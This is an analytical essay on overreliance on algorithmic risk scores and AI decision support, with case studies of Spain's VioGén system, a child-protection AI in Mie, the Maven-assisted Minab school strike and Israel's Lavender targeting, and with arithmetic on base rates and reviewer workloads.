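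new odds = old odds × (how common the fact is in dangerous cases ÷ how common it is in harmless ones).

Suppose a police officer sees a risk score of 5% for a case, then learns a fact that is eight times as common in dangerous cases as in harmless ones. A risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. This is the risk for the women in the table who had received a threat that morning.

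An officer who ignores the fact will underestimate the danger sixfold. But she can also give it too much weight if she forgets the base rate. Von Felten and colleagues note that even physicians have mistaken the share of cancers that a mammogram detects for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. An officer who made a similar mistake could treat a 30% risk as a near certainty.

Meehl himself was a leading defender of formulas, and later evidence has largely supported him. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared human judgement with formulas or fixed rules. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and people did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. Most of this research, though, compares people with formulas rather than testing people who can see a score and reject it.

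In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

An override can fail because the official counts the same evidence twice. If the 5% already takes the threat into account, multiplying the odds by eight exaggerates the risk. An override can also fail because the official overestimates how much a fact reveals. She may be relying on little more than an impression that the husband seemed angry. If that impression is only twice as common in dangerous cases as in other cases, it raises the risk from 5% to about 9.5%.

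Meehl's example therefore supports overriding the score when the official can verify the fact, the score does not already include it, and it is much more common in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. A neighbour's report of a new threat can meet these conditions. A feeling that a couple seemed calm usually does not, and the score is then the better guide. An official who is unsure whether the conditions are met does not have to choose between the score and her own judgement immediately, and a possible 30% risk to somebody's life justifies another interview.

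When staff disagree with a risk score, it can be hard to tell even afterwards whether the staff or the tool was right. When Japan's Children and Families Agency tested its tool on 100 past cases, senior child-protection staff thought the score was too low in 41 and too high in 13. In another eight, the tool gave a range too wide to be useful. The agency shelved the tool, which was reasonable given the missing fields. But the test judged the scores against the staff's opinions, so it does not show how often the staff were right and the tool was wrong.

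### VioGén and the killing of Lobna Hemid

Spanish police use VioGén, a system that estimates how likely a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner is to suffer further abuse. Since 2007, it has spread to all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. A police officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions with yes, no or not applicable. One question asks whether the aggression or threats have escalated in the past six months, and another asks whether the woman has told the man during that time that she intends to leave him. Some answers, such as those about jealousy or suicidal tendencies, count for more than others.

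The result is one of five grades: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women with lower grades mainly receive follow-up calls, while higher grades can bring police patrols, a place in a shelter or, at the extreme, 24-hour surveillance. Officers can overrule the grade, but officials told The New York Times that they keep it about 95% of the time.

That figure alone does not show overreliance, because it includes every case in which the officer would have chosen the same grade without the software. Other evidence is more worrying. AlgorithmWatch, using data up to January 2020, considered VioGén's performance reasonable but reported that few officers had training in gender-based violence and that some relied on the software blindly. A police union said that in some places one officer has more than 100 women to look after.

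The names of the grades may also mislead. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of women graded negligible and 14% of those graded low report being harmed again. A 14% risk of further violence is low only compared with the other cases in the system.

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén graded her risk as low, and the police accepted the grade and sent her home without further protection. They released her husband the next day. Seven weeks later he fatally stabbed Hemid, who was 32 and had four children, and then killed himself.

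The police have not released the completed questionnaire, so outsiders cannot recalculate Hemid's grade or see which answers were wrong. A separate police report, however, noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home, so she may have left things out. Her neighbours had heard her screams, and administrators at her children's school said they had seen signs of trouble. Relatives said that her husband had a life-threatening cancer that made him behave erratically. The police did not interview the neighbours or the school staff, which was a failure of investigation regardless of how the software scored the answers it had.

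Other events happened only after the January assessment. Hemid obtained a restraining order within days, but friends and relatives say her husband largely ignored it, moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and went on threatening her. She was due in court to file for divorce the day after he killed her. A new assessment could have taken these events into account, as could an officer enforcing the order.

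Hemid's brother-in-law says he asked her public lawyer for help, and the lawyer told him the police would do nothing because her score was low. This is one man's account of what a lawyer said about the police. If it is accurate, the police were using the old score as a reason to disregard new evidence, which is a much clearer case of overreliance than the original decision to accept the score.

A risk score more clearly affected a decision in the 2016 case of Stefany González Escarraman. Her husband had punched her in the face and choked her, and police interviewed her for about five hours before VioGén graded her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the VioGén grade and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state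 for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

The man's clean record, the judge's second reason, was less reassuring than it seemed. A man can have a clean record because nobody has reported him, and the same lack of reports can lower his VioGén grade. The judge could also see evidence of the assault, which the grade did not outweigh.

### What the killings show about VioGén

Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and mid-2024, and VioGén had assessed 247 of them. The other three-quarters were not in the system because nobody had reported the violence to the police, so no change to the formula could have helped them.

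The ministry declined to disclose the risk grades of the 247 women. The New York Times found grades for 98 women in reports that a judicial agency published between 2010 and 2022, and 55 of them had been graded negligible or low risk. A high number of low grades is partly to be expected, because most women in the system have them. Of the 92,000 cases open in 2024, 83% were in the groups that VioGén considered to be at little risk.

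If the 83% of women with lower grades made up 56% of those killed, the 17% with higher grades made up the other 44%. Men therefore killed women with higher grades at nearly four times the rate of women with lower grades. The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different years. It may also understate how well VioGén ranks danger, since police gave more protection to women with higher grades, much as doctors gave more care to patients with asthma. The grades are therefore informative, but a low grade falls far short of justifying a decision to stop looking for danger.

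The Interior Ministry replied that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed. It also said that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. Both points are reasonable defenses of the formula, but the second also confirms that a grade can go out of date, which is a problem for anyone still relying on it.

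The ministry called it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had reduced violence, and according to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to 15%. But a comparison over time cannot separate the software's effect from that of police protection and the other measures Spain introduced. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, considers its effectiveness unclear.

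In 2018 the ministry did not approve a proposal by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, to examine VioGén confidentially and free of charge, according to a BBC article republished by Alliance for Hope. Eticas instead tried to work out how the system operates from interviews with survivors and public data on women who had been killed.

Over the years, the ministry has added measures to VioGén that its experts believe are better at predicting homicide, and it has required police to reassess each case within 90 days of an attack. Hemid died after about 50 days, so police could have met that deadline without reassessing her. By 2024 officials were also considering an AI version that would take data from several sources, which could bring in facts from unconnected systems but would not help a woman who is afraid to speak.

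A higher grade does not guarantee safety either. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports on a woman who died in a fire at her home about three weeks after she was graded medium risk. Lina had wanted to change the locks, but her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key.

### The 39% score in Mie

In May 2023, a four-year-old girl died in the Japanese city of Tsu after a child guidance centre, a local office that investigates abuse, decided not to take her into protective custody. The official review found that AI had played almost no part in that decision. Early press reports had suggested that officials left her at home because of an AI score, and Fox News wrongly attributed the decision to the police, writing that they had admitted letting AI influence it.

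On 8 February 2022 the girl's nursery reported bruises on both her cheeks and ears. She had told staff that her mother had squeezed and hit her. The centre decided against taking her into care. Mie Prefecture's committee found that the centre's staff had hardly used the AI analysis in this decision. Login records showed no sign that the caseworker or her superiors had looked at the result that day. The committee said results normally took until the next day to appear, although the software's developer, AiCAN, later said its system displays them immediately.

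Kishimoto and Kudo date the 39% figure to the day after the decision, more than 15 months before the girl died. The figure was the share of similar past cases in which officials had taken the child into care, not an estimate of how likely she was to suffer harm. Such a figure reproduces any mistakes officials made in those cases. Kishimoto and Kudo note that centres often cannot take in even high-risk children when their shelters are full, so the figure may also partly reflect how many beds were free. The two shelters in Mie had 35 places in total.

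The comparison also relied on poor information. The AI searched for past cases with similar answers on the prefecture's risk assessment sheet, but staff had ticked "no" for items they had not checked. A comparison based on those answers would have matched the girl with children who really did not face those dangers. The sheet also could not show her failure to gain weight, because the nursery's measurements had not reached the centre. Nobody updated the 39% figure after February 2022, because staff did not meet the mother and child again.

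Because of these gaps, the number deserved little weight, but they do not explain the decision. The committee found that staff who visited the mother spoke to her only at the front door and did not inspect the bed and toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. She seemed willing to take advice, and they trusted that impression too much, giving it more weight, in the terms of Meehl's example, than the bruises on the child's face.

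They had more than a year to correct the mistake. A planned home visit fell through because of Covid, and the centre dropped the plan when the caseworker changed jobs in April. The girl stopped attending nursery altogether in July 2022. By December the centre knew that she was still absent, that she had missed a health check and that the nursery wanted someone to visit, but it did not send anyone. A nursery worker saw her playing at home in late January 2023, but the centre was reassured mainly by her older sister's regular attendance at school. That was weak evidence, because the younger girl had spent her first two years apart from her mother, who had told a family support centre that she could not feel the child was hers.

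The committee concluded that the caseworker might have noticed signs of neglect if she had seen the girl in December. The girl died of her injuries on 26 May 2023, and police arrested her mother the following month. A criminal court later found that the abuse had been continuous.

A much simpler tool than the AI would have prompted staff to consider taking the girl into care. Mie Prefecture's presentation about the system, *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, lists 15 grounds for considering this, including an injury above the neck and staff no longer being able to see the child or contact the family. The girl's case met the injury criterion in February 2022 and the loss-of-contact criterion later that year. The presentation also tells staff to accept that they will sometimes protect a child who turns out not to have needed it, because a child may die while they wait to be certain.

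On this evidence, overreliance on AI did not cause the death. The committee recommended better use of the software, and the prefecture then told staff to make sure they check its risk assessment. That would probably have changed nothing in this case, since the head of the centre said the 39% score had matched the experts' own view at the time. The committee also recommended that officials see each child in person, which is much more likely to supply the missing facts.

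## The missile strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles destroyed a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American targeting staff could not visit the site, but satellite photographs had shown a school there for years.

The fullest account of how this happened comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also ran Bloomberg's article, under the title *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials described an accumulation of small errors rather than one catastrophic decision, and said they could not share everything they knew. Satellite images and weapons analysis support parts of their account, but outsiders have only the officials' statements about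 how staff used the software.

### An old entry in a database

The school building was once inside the perimeter of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Amnesty International found that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, Military Times reported. By 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances, and an image from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

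Someone glancing at a map could still have taken the school for part of the base, which was less than 100 yards away. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, places both inside the same walled compound. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked next door.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged the changes in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. An official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets did not know. The key information was in a system that the decision-makers did not use, as were the nursery's weight records in the Mie case.

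Military experts told Semafor that a note identifying the building as a school would have taken it off the target list. A note about new walls, the other version of the analyst's discovery, would have given a reader reason to look again.

In February 2026 the main database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Planners wanted strikes that could paralyse Iran's forces before they responded, and gave high priority to the Guard's naval division, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The site was entered into the Maven Smart System under its old label, along with other potential targets, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day.

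People still had to approve the strike. In the assessment process the military calls the "kill chain", a target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to Semafor, reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images for changes. Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone made that request.

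A long chain of reviewers offers less protection than it seems to if they all rely on the same record. If five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing an error in the record, and each checks it independently against different evidence, all five will miss the error only about 3% of the time. If all five only read the record, the last four add no protection. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard can give a legal opinion that would be sound for such a building, even if the record is wrong.

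### The strike and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning. When the news reached the school, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. UN investigators place the strike between 10.30 and 11.30. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), which quotes their report, two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The officials cited by Bloomberg also say there were two missiles, and both accounts identify them as Tomahawks. AP could not verify how many missiles hit the school.

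Nobody has established a final death toll. Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and the explosions left many remains unrecognisable. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks conflicts, spent months matching names to victims. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

Other counts range from 156 to at least 175 dead. The newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, gives the same figures. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, the toll that Iranian state media adopted. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human-rights organisation, told the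 UN Human Rights Council that at least 175 people had died.

Iran's Foreign Ministry claims that the strike killed more than 170 schoolchildren, not counting adults, which is far more children than anyone else has counted. Iran's official figures are also sometimes inconsistent. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the judiciary's news agency as saying that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. The Airwars range has the best support because it starts from named people.

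### What Maven did and what staff expected

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture that staff can use to plan strikes. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which included working out how each would serve the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry.

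Software can display a database entry beside a satellite photograph without checking whether the two agree. It is not clear why some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information, but said that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir has an interest in describing its duties narrowly. It also added a check of this kind after the strike, which suggests that Maven's earlier safeguards were inadequate.

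If the officials are right, this was overreliance, because staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that the intelligence was current. They may still have had good reason to trust Maven to organise data and rank targets.

An invented example shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list are out of date. Software that catches 90% of outdated entries, with no false alarms, will flag 18 and leave two among the other 982, so an unflagged target has about a 0.2% chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for outdated entries, it will flag none of them, and the chance is 2%. Staff who wrongly believe it is checking will expect two outdated targets when there are 20.

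Whether individual staff were at fault depends on what they could have known. They could have asked whether Maven flagged old intelligence, because Palantir employees, among them former senior military officers, worked inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. But if an instructor or a company representative had told staff that it did, believing it would have been reasonable, and the fault would lie with whoever told them. It would also help to know whether Maven showed when each target was last reviewed, since a date several years old would have been a warning.

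The case against Central Command as an organisation is stronger. A headquarters that puts a system at the centre of its targeting needs to know which checks the system performs and make sure its staff know too. The US Army had failed in a similar way with Patriot, when crews' training did not cover test results showing that Patriot could misclassify aircraft.

### Speed and missing reviewers

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, but the officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets.

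Haste and overreliance can reinforce each other. A reviewer short of time has more reason to assume that the software has already checked the intelligence. Software that prepares a list in minutes also lets commanders ask for longer lists. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate. He added that because machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a design flaw can easily have outsized consequences.

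Central Command also had fewer people whose job was to look for civilians. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent such mistakes. It hired about 166 people, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

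No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. They typically included mapping the civilian surroundings, assessing who was likely to be present and developing less dangerous ways to carry out a strike.

It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school. One person could not have examined more than 1,000 targets in any depth, and ten people would have had over 100 each. But according to Semafor, Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings, so a reviewer with time to search for the site would probably have found it too.

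The cuts also stopped work on the Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who joined the office responsible for that work in 2024, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Some of the failure therefore predates Hegseth, as does the analyst's overlooked discovery.

### Whether AI is to blame

In March, sources told Semafor that outdated data from people was to blame. They said staff had selected the base as a target in advance, probably from a list the military had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Semafor concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong. Six months later, officials told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that overreliance was one of several causes.

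Most of what the two sets of sources said is compatible. Semafor suggested that analysts might have known about the school but failed to add it to the targeting database, which is close to what officials later described. A fixed site from an old list can also pass through Maven when planners decide what to hit first.

The accounts conflict over whether the software's role mattered. The officials Bloomberg cited deserve more weight on this point because they took part in the inquiry, although they too chose what to disclose. They did not say how much of Maven's recommendation came from AI rather than from ordinary software that sorted targets by the planners' priorities.

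Semafor also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people. A test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, casts some doubt on this. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, researchers gave models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the base, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials when told the images were real and in 72% when told they came from a video game. The other models marked it less often.

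The test does not show what Maven did in February, or that any of these models contributed to the strike. The request also encouraged mistakes, since it was worded as if the photographs contained military targets. A system that compared old and new images, or searched for the site by name, might well have done better, but AI doesn't make those checks unless someone builds it to and asks for them.

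Crootof, a law professor writing in Lawfare, blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. Mistaken strikes happened long before Maven. She cites research that examined more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. She thinks bad data probably caused the Minab strike, and that blaming the technology would distract from institutions that had abandoned their own safeguards.

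Her argument does not rule out overreliance, although her title contrasts the Pentagon with AI. She counts automation bias among the risks of military AI, and warns that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster and with more confidence. Her example of automation bias is the Vincennes. She says its Aegis system labelled the airliner as a fighter, which contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account. She wrote in April, before officials told Bloomberg what staff had expected of Maven. The process she wants the Pentagon to overhaul includes what people may leave to software and who confirms that the software can do it.

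Palantir may be right that there is no evidence of a fault in its software, but overreliance does not require a fault, as with Ford's BlueCruise. Despite its headline, O'Connor's article cites former officials who say that AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

A person probably gave the final order. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This doesn't much affect the officials' criticism, which is about what staff thought the software had already checked before the order.

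The contribution of overreliance is harder to judge. Staff who knew that Maven did not look for stale intelligence might have checked the site themselves, but with so little time and so few reviewers, they might have approved it anyway. The uncorrected database entry seems to be the more fundamental cause, because nobody would have needed a warning if the building had been labeled correctly.

### The UN finding and the American response

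In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the finding covered the Minab strike and another the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. The mission is a panel of independent experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022, and its report is not legally binding.

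The mission concluded that the missiles had been aimed at the school building, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. This fits the officials' account that the missiles were accurate but the building was wrongly labelled in the database. The mission also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The mission went further than the officials. It said that the failure to verify the target was worse than negligence, and that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is compatible with the claim of overreliance, because the finding concerns the United States as a whole. Staff could have relied too much on Maven, thinking that it had checked the intelligence and that the risk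 was small, while officials above them knowingly accepted the risks of moving fast with few reviewers.

The sources also disagree about why the United States chose the site, and this discrepancy is harder to resolve. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Officials cited by Bloomberg instead traced the choice to the old classification and the plan to attack the Guard's navy. Both accounts could be true if someone had added a report about a commander to the old entry. But if the commander was the main reason for the strike, Maven's recommendation mattered less, and a warning about old data might not have prevented the strike.

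The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest in May when, according to Shalev, he said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, but also told reporters that he didn't think the United States had done it. In July he said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

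The White House dismissed the UN report, and a spokeswoman said that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The Pentagon declined to comment on the findings and told Bloomberg that the incident was still under investigation.

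Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. On 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the Minab strike and three weeks after the midterm elections, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and there was no news of a release by 3 December. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

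### The change to Maven

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The functions look for facts that would disqualify the target and flag errors or inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many outdated entries the software misses or how many accurate ones it flags.

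This is close to what some staff had thought Maven was already doing. If the new functions compare a target's classification with recent photographs, they might detect a new wall or a playground. They could not find the analyst's note from 2019 unless someone had connected Maven to the system that held it. Staff will also have better reason to treat an unflagged target as safe, so it becomes more important that they know how often the check misses an error. In the invented list of 1,000 targets, a check that caught half of the outdated entries would still miss ten.

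Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm in AI tools and therefore don't get them. Palantir had some of these features working within seven months of the strike, which suggests that at least those were feasible. Lewis thinks a bigger danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Central Command could check by comparing what Maven flagged, and what it did not, with what the missiles hit.

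## Human approval without the time or means to refuse

People had to approve the Minab strike before anyone launched a missile. Armies and insurers often defend their software by saying that a human makes the decision, but this is reassuring only if the human could have decided otherwise. Nominal review is human approval given without the time, information or authority needed to refuse. It adds a name and a date to the file but doesn't change the outcome.

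### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the case and information that doesn't come from the system, because otherwise she can only check whether its output looks plausible. She needs the authority to stop or at least delay the action. She must also be able to refuse without being punished, such as with a reprimand or a poor appraisal.

A person can still sign when any one of these conditions is missing. A doctor may have a whole afternoon for each file, but if she sees only the software's summary, rereading it won't reveal what it left out. A bank clerk may know that a decision is wrong, but the software may let him add a comment without letting him change the result. The absence of a penalty is the easiest condition to overlook because it isn't in the written procedure. A nurse may have full power to overrule a program, but if her manager counts each overruling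 against her, she will overrule it only in the worst cases.

A real review can also become a formality, even if the rules stay the same, when reviewers lose skills they no longer practise. Gitau fears this could happen to pathologists.

The value of a reviewer's approval depends on which recommendations she would refuse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If the reviewer approves them all, 10% of the approved recommendations are wrong, the same share as without a review. If she refuses half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, she approves 905, of which 50 are wrong, so the error rate falls to 5.5%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that a review is a formality.

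### How many cases a person can review

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to calculate. Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, about as many as the targets the United States struck on the first day of its war on Iran. Ten reviewers working all 24 hours would have 14.4 minutes for each recommendation. If each reviewer worked an eight-hour shift, they would have 4.8 minutes, or 2.4 if two of them had to examine every recommendation separately. Giving one reviewer an hour for each recommendation would take 125 people on eight-hour shifts.

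Fourteen minutes is very little time to find out who lives in a house, though it may be plenty to check that a form is complete. At 20 seconds per review, one person can approve 180 recommendations an hour and finish all 1,000 in about five and a half hours. The organisation could then truthfully say that a human had reviewed every case. A lawsuit against the American insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors worked even faster, denying claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

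Software makes this problem worse when it speeds up the recommendations but not the checks. In a 2021 book advocating such software, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described people as a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them.

### Lavender

+972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported the 20-second figure in an investigation of Israel's war in Gaza, which the AI Incident Database republished in *‘Lavender’* (2024). The investigation relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used AI to generate targets.

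According to the officers, a program called Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and at its peak the program marked 37,000 of them. On days when the army was short of targets, it lowered the threshold so that the program marked more people.

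Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For alleged junior militants, officers checked identity only by confirming that the target was a man, often from his voice. One officer, B., said that this took him about 20 seconds and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

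At that speed, checking all 37,000 people would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. The check could catch women marked by mistake, because the army believed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. But it could not catch the most common error B. described, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Even listening to that man's voice for 20 minutes would not have revealed the mistake, because the officer needed different information, such as evidence of who was using the phone.

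The investigation contains less information about authority and penalties. Officers said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order, and B. said superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. Such pressure would make refusal harder, but it is weaker evidence of a penalty than a disciplinary rule would be.

If the 90% figure came from a random sample of about 300 people, it would normally be within three or four percentage points of the true rate. The army would then have known roughly how often Lavender was wrong, but not which people it had wrongly marked. The estimate would also apply only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but that is not an estimate of how many people the army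 killed by mistake, because it did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and the error rate could have been higher at a lower threshold.

The officers described a second check, on how many civilians a strike would kill, and this one sometimes stopped attacks. They said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said that when the army temporarily lowered the limit to five, officers found it hard to attack because they could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* emphasises this check in the army's defence. The point is fair, but a limit on civilian deaths does not establish that the target is a militant. Officers can review the expected deaths properly and still approve the strike with only a nominal review of the target.

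### The army's denial and the film NAZA

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and that the army assesses expected civilian harm for each strike. The IDF also says its procedures require an authorised intelligence officer to approve every target an analyst identifies.

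Much of this denial concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what people did. Both accounts could be accurate, since an analyst can spend 20 seconds on a target and still satisfy a rule requiring her to verify it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Accounts contradict each other on whether the army has a system that predicts who is a militant. The best evidence against the army's denial, which doesn't depend on anonymous witnesses, is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He said that the army had a system for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, that it had used the system in Gaza in May 2021, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe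 that no such system existed, but it does not show how officers reviewed targets after October 2023.

The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026, raised the number of witnesses to 24. Its directors, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, interviewed Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and disguised their faces and voices. The title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to ICS Film's *Venice 2026 review* (2026), an officer in the film says that Lavender is wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the original investigation.

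The film's twenty-four witnesses are better than the 2024 investigation's six, but they are not separate confirmation. Abraham also reported that investigation, and the film builds on articles from 2023 to 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*. Some of the film's witnesses had already testified for those articles.

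The army "categorically rejects" the allegations and says that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served, according to NDTV's *Israeli Army "Categorically Rejects" Alleged AI Use In Targeting Gazans*. It also argues that the witnesses mostly describe the early intelligence stages, not the much broader process of planning and approving strikes, as Berman reports in *Netanyahu calls for criminal investigation into soldiers who appeared on NAZA film*. The second objection deserves more attention, because someone who spends 20 seconds on a name may not know what a commander checks afterwards. But a later reviewer who assumes that the analyst has already confirmed the man's identity may not check it again.

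In October 2026 the army published a 17-page response. JNS's *Netanyahu calls for criminal investigation against ‘NAZA’ film participants* quotes the army's statement that AI "has never independently selected targets". The officers say that people approved the AI's choices, so their account could be true even if AI never acted independently.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for a criminal investigation of the film's participants for both defamation and exposing classified information. The army was already examining whether the film had used classified material, according to *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* (Yehoshua, 2026). Concern about leaks is somewhat at odds with the suggestion that the witnesses may never have served. It doesn't confirm their account of Lavender, because the film could reveal some real secrets and still be wrong about other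 things.

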